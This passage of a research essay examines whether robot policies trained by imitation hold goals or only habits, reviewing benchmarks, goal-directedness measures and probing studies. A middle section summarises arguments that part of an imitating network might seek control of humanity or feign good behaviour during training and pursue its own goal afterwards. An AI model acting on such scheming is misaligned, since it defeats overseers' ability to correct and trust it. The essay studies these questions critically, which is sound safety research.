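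De Haan and colleagues propose finding the true causes by intervening, either by asking the expert what to do in selected situations or by running several candidate policies to see which earns the most reward. For the table, the equivalent would be to ask operators to throw dishes away and record what they do. Ai and colleagues had no recordings of the reversed tasks, so π0.7 presumably learned to follow these commands by training on other scenes, where the instructions varied more.

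### Garbled, blank and altered commands

Several recent studies changed the instruction but kept the scene the same. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, with 50 attempts per task. In one example, they replaced an instruction to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket with "xxx". The robot made nearly the same movements and still reached for the salad dressing.

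In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a blank instruction to OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA. Its success on the Object suite hardly changed, and they report a significant drop only on the Long suite. The lack of a significant drop on the Goal suite is hard to reconcile with Lian and colleagues' result, since a blank instruction should leave the task ambiguous there too.

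Fei and colleagues then changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, a test closer to the reversed table task. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the attempts they examined, the robot fetched the original object. When told to pick up the butter, for example, it picked up the alphabet soup.

When Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions without changing the task, success fell by an average of 25 percentage points across ten models. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 61.0%. Rewording could not have this effect on a policy that ignored the words, so these figures don't support their conclusion that VLAs tend to ignore instructions completely.

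Newer work also finds that the words matter, some more than others. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that random sentences lowered success for all four models tested on LIBERO, and that replacing a noun generally did less harm. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff (2026) transferred internal activity between runs of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 with different instructions and measured how the actions changed. Empty instructions and words about direction strongly affected both models' actions, while abstract rewording and the names of absent objects had much less effect.

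A policy may follow the direction in an instruction correctly only when the camera image is familiar. In *LA4VLA* (2026), a policy received opposite instructions for the same scene. When it saw the camera image from the recording, its movements ended in clearly different places and a measure of their separation was 0.55, but this fell to 0.05 with another image of the same scene.

A robot can react to an instruction without obeying it. If it fumbles when given a nonsense instruction but fetches the soup when told to fetch the butter, the instruction does more to trigger the robot's behaviour than to determine its goal.

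### Goal or habit

Suppose someone tells a robot to put plates in the trash, and it puts them in the tub instead. It may be pursuing its operators' goal of a properly cleared table, or only repeating their habit.

The operators put plates in the tub because that was the task, and would presumably have put them in the trash if the team had asked. A robot that ignores the command therefore lacks its operators' general intention to do as instructed. It could still have acquired the narrower goal of getting dishes into the tub. We could test this by moving the tub. A robot with that goal should put the plate in the tub at its new position, while a robot that had only learned a habitual movement would drop the plate where the tub used to be.

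Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test by moving the target object. OpenVLA and π0 failed every time once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position in the simulator, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4 units. The gripper went to where the object had stood in training. When they removed the salad dressing, the robot closed its gripper on empty air, and when they put a can of soup in its place, the robot took the soup.

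This looks like habit and not just clumsiness, because a robot trying to reach the bottle would not head for where the bottle used to be. Such a movement comes from the operators' intention, but serves it only while the scene stays the same.

These results come from policies trained on LIBERO, where the test tasks match the training tasks except for small shifts in the objects' positions. They don't show that π0.7 has only habits. Its success with reversed commands is evidence that it has more than habits, at least for sorting objects on a table.

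### Folding shirts with heavier arms

The other experiment kept the same instruction but changed the robot. Physical Intelligence had collected most of its laundry-folding data on a robot with two lightweight arms. Ai and colleagues then ran π0.7 on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier, have different grippers, and stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge. The company had no recordings of this robot folding laundry.

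For comparison, the team recruited ten of its operators, all in the top 2% by experience, with an average of 375 hours of steering robots. They knew the lighter robot well, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each made three attempts without practising first. The shirt started flat, and the operators had the same time limit as the policy. An attempt could earn one point for each of three folds and up to three more for the quality of the result. It counted as a success only if it earned all six points.

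| | Average progress | Success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with generated subgoal images | 85.6% | 80% |
| Ten expert operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |

Thirty attempts can't produce a success rate of 80.6%, since 24 successes make 80.0% and 25 make 83.3%. One of the published figures is probably slightly off, but the discrepancy matters little because chance alone would typically shift the result of 30 attempts by about 7 points. If π0.7 made a similar number of attempts, the true rates could still differ by 15 points or more. The results suggest that π0.7 did roughly as well as experts on their first tries. Operators with a day's practice on these arms might well do better.

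π0.7 also gripped the cloth differently on the UR5e arms than operators had on the lighter robot. The operators often tilted the gripper to hold the fabric against the table before lifting it. π0.7 lowered the gripper vertically, which Ai and colleagues consider better suited to the way the UR5e arms move.

### A new grasp for the same fold

Reaching the same end by new means is a classic sign of a goal. If someone cycles to the office every day and takes the train when the bicycle breaks, we conclude that they want to get to the office and don't just enjoy cycling. If π0.7 switched to a vertical grasp because that gets the shirt folded, it kept its operators' goal but changed the movement. A robot that reaches for a missing bottle repeats the movement even though it no longer serves the goal.

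Ai and colleagues give another, weaker example. Operators of the lighter robot put shirts into a paper bag by holding the bag open with one arm and inserting the shirts with the other. π0.7 did the task on a UR5e that had only one arm, so no policy could have copied the operators' method.

The vertical grasp may also have a simpler explanation. Operators had used the two UR5e arms for other tasks, such as putting a pouch in a backpack and nesting plastic containers. If they usually grasped objects from above because of how the arms are mounted, π0.7 could have learned to grasp that way with these arms. It would then have combined two habits that no operator had ever put together: this grasp and the sequence of folds it had learned on the lighter robot.

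The control method makes this more plausible. In these tests, π0.7 specified joint positions for the arm, and the same joint positions put a longer arm's gripper in a different place. So the policy could hardly have carried over the tilted grasp unchanged, and it probably had to rely on the UR5e recordings to position the gripper. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that π0.7 may succeed at new tasks mainly by "remixing" skills from other situations, which they regard as the essence of combining skills in new ways.

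A robot can recombine old skills and still have a goal, since people also solve new problems with movements they already know. Whether this robot has a goal depends on why it chose this grasp. It may have chosen the grasp because that leads to a folded shirt, or because that is the usual grasp on these arms.

One way to tell is to make the usual grasp a poor choice. Suppose 90% of the UR5e grasps in the training data are vertical and 10% are tilted. We put the shirt under a low shelf, where a vertical grasp works 20% of the time and a tilted one 80%. A robot that grasps in the usual proportions will succeed in 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of its attempts. A robot that chooses its grasp to help it fold the shirt should mostly tilt the gripper and succeed nearly 80% of the time. The test works only if no operator reached under a shelf in the training data, because otherwise the robot could have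 copied the tilted grasp from those examples.

The training recordings could also help. After π0.7 used an air fryer successfully, Ai and colleagues searched the training data for where it might have learned this. They found two of their own episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, and some recordings in an open dataset. A similar search could show how often UR5e operators grasped thin or soft objects from above. The team could then retrain the policy without those episodes. If the vertical grasp disappeared, the policy had probably learned it from those episodes, although the retrained policy might also lack the skill it needed to pursue the goal.

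The subgoal images need a separate test, because the 80% success rate depended on them. Ai and colleagues suggest that the world model predicts which grasps would be reasonable for the new robot, and that π0.7 uses the resulting images as a hint. π0.7 could also fold shirts on these arms without the images, though less well. If it still grasps vertically without them, the world model can't be the only source of the new method. If the grasp instead follows the image, even when the image shows a grasp that fails, then the world model determined the method and π0.7 carried it out.

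## Tests for a goal of the policy's own

π0.7 may have changed its grasp because that gets the shirt folded, or it may only have combined two habits. AI safety researchers disagree about whether a network that learns by imitation could ever pursue a goal that its demonstrators didn't have. They mostly argue about systems far more capable than a robot that folds shirts, but their arguments describe how such a goal might arise, which helps in deciding what to test for.

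### Could imitation create a new goal?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that even a very advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did, so a system that took control and let everyone die would be a poor imitation of anybody. They also answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion, most of which describe how one part of a network might take over the imitator for its own ends. They rewrote these arguments from blog posts, online comments and papers, so the original proponents might put them differently.

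Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the "attention director" argument in 2008. In Cohen and Hutter's version, it runs as follows.

1. An imitator predicts what a person would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to attend to and what to think about.
3. Some part of the imitator has to make these decisions for the sake of an accurate prediction, so that part has a goal.
4. Most goals are easier to reach with control over humanity and its resources.
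5. The part with the goal will recognise this and seek control.

Cohen and Hutter mainly attack the last two steps. To act on a goal, this part of the network needs a model of what its decisions affect. So far, its decisions have changed only the calculation of the next prediction, because engineers build computers so that a calculation affects nothing outside until it produces its output. A model in which its decisions affect only this calculation therefore explains everything this part has observed. A model in which they also affect the outside world needs an extra connection that it has never observed, so it should favour the simpler model. This part may contain a lot of information about the world, since it helps to predict people, but it has no evidence that its decisions can change the world.

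The reply fits plain cloning well, because an operator's recording stays the same whatever the network predicts. It fits π∗0.6 less well, because that policy's own movements changed what happened to the shirt, and the results went into its next round of training.

In the "deceptive alignment" argument, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, part of the network has some other goal. This part realises that it is in training and that training will change it if it predicts badly, so it imitates people well until training ends, then pursues its own goal.

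Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt this. First, the scheming part would need to believe that it will still exist after the current prediction and that its outputs will later affect the world, but neither belief helps it imitate people. Second, the network must also contain another part that works out what a person would do. During training, the scheming part only approves that answer, and a fixed "yes" would work equally well. Training should therefore gradually repurpose the scheming part's weights to improve the predictions. They admit that this isn't conclusive, because the two parts might share weights in some networks.

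Another of the six arguments applies more closely to robots. Yudkowsky points out that a network that can simulate a person planning must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planner needs a goal, and that its plans have no effect until something carries them out. A network that imitates people would use the planner to work out what a person with a certain goal would do. By this reasoning, a cloned policy that plans the next fold is pursuing the operator's goal rather than one of its own.

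When Grilo (2024) posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum under its original title, Matthew Barnett objected to its opening argument. He wrote that people have never been able to take over the world, so we can't infer from history what a person with that ability, or an imitator, would do. Barnett still expects imitators to be safe, but only because he doubts that they will become powerful enough to take over. Grilo replied that most people stop taking risks for more wealth once they have plenty, and that a good imitator would do the same. Geoffrey Miller objected that some people want humanity to die out, and an imitator could copy them.

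Both objections are about dangerous goals that an imitator could copy from people, so they don't support the claim that imitation creates new ones. They do show that we can't tell from the recordings what a clone will do in a situation no demonstrator faced.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) cover part of this gap in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They prove a limit on how likely an imitator is to cause any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. The guarantee doesn't extend to a policy cloned from fixed recordings, because it requires an imitator that can ask the demonstrator what to do, often at first and then less and less. The protection also weakens when training includes a reward. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2025), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argue that keeping a reward-trained agent close to a model that only predicts trusted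 behaviour doesn't reliably prevent bad behaviour.

### Measuring goal-directedness by prediction

These arguments concern what imitation is likely to produce. To find out whether a particular policy has a goal, we need a measurement. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure called maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), based on Dennett's idea that we may ascribe a goal when doing so helps us predict behaviour.

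1. Choose a possible goal and write it as a utility function $U$, which gives each outcome a value.
2. For every level of success that some policy could reach, from the worst to the best, find the policy that reaches this level but is otherwise as random as possible. Call the set of these policies $Q_U$.
3. Pick the policy in $Q_U$ that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Compare its predictions with those of a uniform guess, which gives every action the same probability.

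$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{q\in Q_U}\;\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\log q(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{n}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's own policy, $a_t$ is its action in situation $s_t$, and $n$ is the number of actions available. The score is never negative, and for a single decision it can't exceed $\log n$. Because step 2 includes every level of success, a clumsy system can still get a positive score. In one of the paper's examples, a mouse that can go left or right scores 0.19 if it heads for the cheese 80% of the time, and $\log 2$, or 0.69, if it always does.

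Suppose a robot at a crossing can go left, right, forward or back, and operator A always went left. To test for the goal "left", we give that exit a value of 1 and the others 0. Each policy in $Q_U$ gives "left" some probability $q$ and splits the rest evenly among the other three exits. The policy with $q=1$ predicts A perfectly, so A scores 0 − log(1/4) = log 4, or about 1.39.

Operator B always went right, and a clone learned from equal amounts of both operators' data, so it goes left half the time and right half the time. For the goal "left", the best predictor has $q=0.5$ and gives each other exit a probability of 1/6. The clone scores

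$$0.5\log 0.5+0.5\log\tfrac16+\log 4\approx 0.14$$

For the goal "left or right", the best predictor gives each of those two exits a probability of 0.5, and the clone scores log 0.5 + log 4 = 0.69.

| Possible goal | Operator A | Clone of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.39 | 0.14 |
| Right | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Left or right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Forward | 0.29 | 0.29 |

In the last row, the clone never goes forward yet scores twice as high for "forward" as for "left", because MEG counts reliable avoidance as much as reliable pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance at the goal, which would turn the 0.29 into −0.29.

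### "Left or right": a discovery or an artefact?

Operator A wanted to go left and operator B wanted to go right, but the clone scores highest for the goal "left or right", which neither operator had.

On Dennett's standard, we could call this a discovery. No description of the clone in terms of these four exits can score above 0.69, because the best prediction of a random choice between two exits gives each a probability of 0.5. If the description that predicts best is the right one, then the clone has a goal, "left or right", that it didn't get from anyone.

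But any system that avoids two of the four exits and chooses evenly between the other two gets the same score, log 4 − log 2, whatever the reason. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any policy that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score if we count its own actions as the goal. They suggest looking at effects on the world instead.

That helps but doesn't settle the matter. Suppose A and B took different routes around an obstacle to the same place. "Left or right" then amounts to getting past the obstacle, which both of them wanted. If A was instead going to the kitchen and B to the workshop, "left or right" is a by-product of combining their recordings. The clone scores 0.69 in both cases, so we can't tell from the score whether the operators shared an aim.

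We can learn more by blocking the left exit. A system whose goal is to get past the obstacle should now always go right, while a clone that only repeats its operators' choices may still try to go left half the time. If we score both for getting past, the first gets 1.39 and the second 0.14. MacDermott and colleagues point out that MEG describes behaviour only under the conditions of the test. They suggest that changes like this one might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but leave that to future work. Without this test, the clone's score of 0.69 accurately measures how predictable it is, but is poor evidence that it has acquired a goal.

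The score also depends on whether the goal includes the instruction. Suppose we tell the clone "left" half the time and "right" the other half, and it always goes the way it is told. If we leave the instruction out of the goal, the best score is again 0.69, and we would mistake an obedient robot for an indifferent one. If the goal is "the exit that the user named", the clone scores 1.39.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG only in a small simulated grid, where it fell towards zero as they made a policy's moves more random. Calculating MEG requires the ability to run other policies in the same environment, so recordings of a system's behaviour are not enough. For a robot arm that outputs a chunk of 16 numbers per timestep, the calculation may be impractical even in simulation.

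### A language model in a maze

Behaviour alone can't show whether a system failed because it wasn't trying or because it misjudged its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore combined tests of behaviour with an examination of the network's internals. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square in a grid. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. They ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and ranged from open floors to mazes.

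On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the model's steps lay on a shortest path to the goal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Arghal and colleagues then rotated or mirrored the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which makes the task harder. The results didn't change significantly, so the model wasn't relying on quirks of particular layouts.

They also placed a key in some grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17.0% of runs. Only about 3% of its steps were off the shortest path, but 75% of those led towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often with the key present than without it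 (71.4% against 75.5%). These percentages fit 98 pairs of runs, so the difference is four runs and could be luck.

Nobody had asked for the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text that people collect keys, for instance in games. If so, its attraction to the key came from the people who wrote that text, much as RT-2's choice of an energy drink may have come from an advertiser.

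They trained probes, which are small networks that predict information from another network's internal activity. One probe predicted what each square of the grid contained. It was right for about 70% of squares and usually placed the goal within about two squares of its true position. The model's internal representation of the grid therefore seems to be rough, which might explain some of its mistakes. Depending on the size of the grid, between 42% and 74% of the model's wrong steps would have been right if the grid had matched the decoded map. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because two of the four directions are often equally good in an open grid, and a random step would then be right half the time.

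Another probe predicted the model's next ten steps all at once. From the activity before the model began to reason in words, it got the next step right in 40% of cases and all of the next four in 13%. From the activity after the reasoning, it got 54% and 9%. Random guessing would get four steps right in only 0.4% of cases, but beating that is weak evidence that the activity contains information about later steps, because paths often run straight and a probe could simply repeat its first prediction. The drop from 13% to 9% is better evidence, because a probe that only repeated its first prediction should have done better on four steps once that prediction improved. The earlier activity therefore probably does contain some of this information.

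None of this shows that the internal map or plan causes the model's steps, and Arghal and colleagues say that causal links have yet to be established.

### Running the same tests on a cloned robot

A standard algorithm finds the shortest path through a grid, so every step is either right or wrong. But nobody can calculate the best way to fold a shirt, so a robot test would do better to score choices between outcomes, such as which container a plate goes into.

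Mirroring the scene is also harder with a robot. If the tub moves to the other side of the table, the robot may fail because no operator ever reached there. Researchers would first have to check that the robot can make the movement, and then whether it does so for the right reason. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method like this for language models, which estimates what a model can do and then how fully it uses that ability for a task.

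The robot equivalent of the useless key has to be chosen carefully. If a robot told to hand someone a plate puts it in a nearby tub instead, its operators' habits explain this. To detect an aim from another source, we could use an object that no operator ever handled but whose purpose is clear from web images. For example, while the robot moves an envelope from one tray to another, we could put a letterbox on the table in some trials and an equally conspicuous box in others. If the robot moves the envelope towards the letterbox but not towards the box, the operators can't be responsible. The aim would still have come from people, in this case those who produced the pretraining data.

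A probe for plans would have to predict further ahead than the policy's output. π0 predicts 50 actions at once, so a probe that reads the next second of movement only repeats what the policy is about to output. A probe for plans should instead predict how the attempt will end, and do so better than a probe given only the camera images, since the scene often reveals the task. How researchers read the activity also matters. Wulff cites a study of five VLAs in which averaging the activity over a network's input positions destroyed information critical for the actions.

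Can-Paired would be a good dataset for this, because its demonstrations begin in nearly the same way but end in two different ways. Researchers could test whether a probe of the policy's internal activity shortly before the grasp predicts that the can will go into the bin. Most VLAs can't carry a decision over from one action chunk to the next, so the probe probably wouldn't do much better than chance before the paths separate. The policy would have to work out any lasting goal again from the scene each time. If the probe did predict the ending, researchers would still have to alter the activity it reads and see whether the ending changes. Without that step, the result would provide no causal evidence for ascribing a goal to the policy.

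### What probing and steering of VLAs has found

Researchers can already steer VLAs, meaning that they alter the network's internal activity while the robot moves. So far, most of this work concerns features of the scene or the movement. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) matches activity inside the network to words in the backbone's vocabulary, and finds patterns that correspond to ideas such as speed and direction. Strengthening these patterns changes the robot's behaviour without retraining, so they help cause its actions. But changing a robot's speed doesn't show what goal it is moving towards. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) applies similar methods to models that follow written directions through a building, and studies which ideas about navigation survive robot training and can still influence the route.

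*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) comes closer to outcomes. Earlier probes looked for quantities such as where an object is now. This work asks whether a probe can use the network's activity to predict

$$\psi(F_{\mathbf u}(x))$$

where $x$ is the current state of the world, $F_{\mathbf u}(x)$ is the state after a candidate series of movements $\mathbf u$, and $\psi$ is the quantity of interest, such as the height of a cup. If this succeeds, the network's activity carries information about what a movement would do. That is still only something like a belief. A policy whose activity reveals that a cup will fall has no goal about the cup unless this information affects which movement it chooses.

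Of these studies, *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) deals most directly with outcomes. Its method sorts a policy's attempts into successes and failures, then pushes the policy's internal activity towards the pattern found in successes.

1. The policy makes 15 attempts at a task, and the simulator or the real result shows which ones succeeded.
2. For the successes and the failures separately, the method calculates a filter that keeps the directions in which the activity varies a lot. A direction with variance $\lambda$ passes through with strength $\lambda/(\lambda+\alpha^{-2})$, where $\alpha$ is a setting.
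3. It combines the two filters into one that keeps what the success filter keeps and the failure filter doesn't.
4. When the robot runs, the activity passes through a blend of this combined filter and no filter at all.

Suppose the success filter passes two directions at a strength of 0.9. The failure filter passes the first at 0.2 and the second at 0.9. The method's rule for combining filters gives the first direction a strength of 1/(1/0.9 + 1/0.8 − 1), or about 0.73, and the second about 0.10. With an equal blend in the last step, the first keeps 87% of its strength and the second 55%.

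Miao and colleagues report that the method raised average success by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and more than 40 on a real robot, which had to open a drawer, close a microwave and put a toy duck in a cabinet. The policies tested included π0.5. On two of the simulated benchmarks, the researchers used versions from early in training because fully trained ones rarely failed. The gains are therefore stronger evidence that the method helps mediocre policies than that it improves good ones.

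Steering can change whether a robot succeeds, not only how it moves, but this doesn't show that the policy represents success as a goal. Successful attempts may involve a firmer grip or a steadier approach, and strengthening those would also raise the success rate. Miao and colleagues found that failures look alike across tasks, while successes are mostly specific to one task. This fits both explanations, because a representation of the desired result and the movements a task requires would both be specific to that task.

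Can-Paired could help here too. Suppose we counted the tosses as successes and steered the policy before the grasp. If it then tossed the can nearly every time, we would know that something inside it controls how the attempt ends. None of these studies shows that a cloned policy represents an outcome and moves as it does because of that representation.

### Is there a fact to find?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that behavioural tests could ever reveal a goal, and not only because it is hard to say exactly which goal a system has. MEG assumes that nothing outside the system responds with aims of its own. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. The same problem arises when a robot folds shirts with a person, but not when it folds them alone.

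They also object to looking for goals inside the network. The same goal can take different forms in different networks, so a probe that finds it in one may miss it in another. A system may also have a goal that it doesn't fully represent. A mouse looking for cheese, for example, may represent it only as something yellow. They cite research on mice in which brain activity tracked progress through a task without explicitly representing the goal. A robot might likewise register that a fold is three-quarters finished without representing a folded shirt.

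To support the point about different forms, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Weights are particularly hard to read because swapping two units in a network, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the behaviour. The result is a problem for reading goals from weights, but less of one for the studies above, which read a network's activity while it works.

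I think the best reply accepts that goal-directedness is relative to a description. A passenger's speed also depends on whether we measure it against the train or the ground, yet each measurement can be right or wrong. Once we choose which outcomes to compare, it is a matter of fact whether "plates in the tub" or "plates where the tub used to be" better predicts the robot's behaviour after someone moves the tub. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

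The two kinds of test can also correct each other. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* gives the example of two maze-solving programs that behave alike. We can only tell by looking inside them whether one searches systematically and the other follows good rules of thumb. The post also conjectures that if a goal is complicated enough and the environments are varied enough, a system that behaves as if it had a goal will have one built into its workings. A policy trained on thousands of varied tasks might meet that condition, but one that has only folded T-shirts on one table hardly does.

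The reply doesn't help with descriptions of a goal that no test could separate. Suppose a robot folds shirts for one customer who likes every fold it makes. "A folded shirt" and "a satisfied customer" then predict the same behaviour, and nothing the robot has learned distinguishes them. The question of which one it really wants may have no answer until it meets a customer who prefers shirts on hangers.
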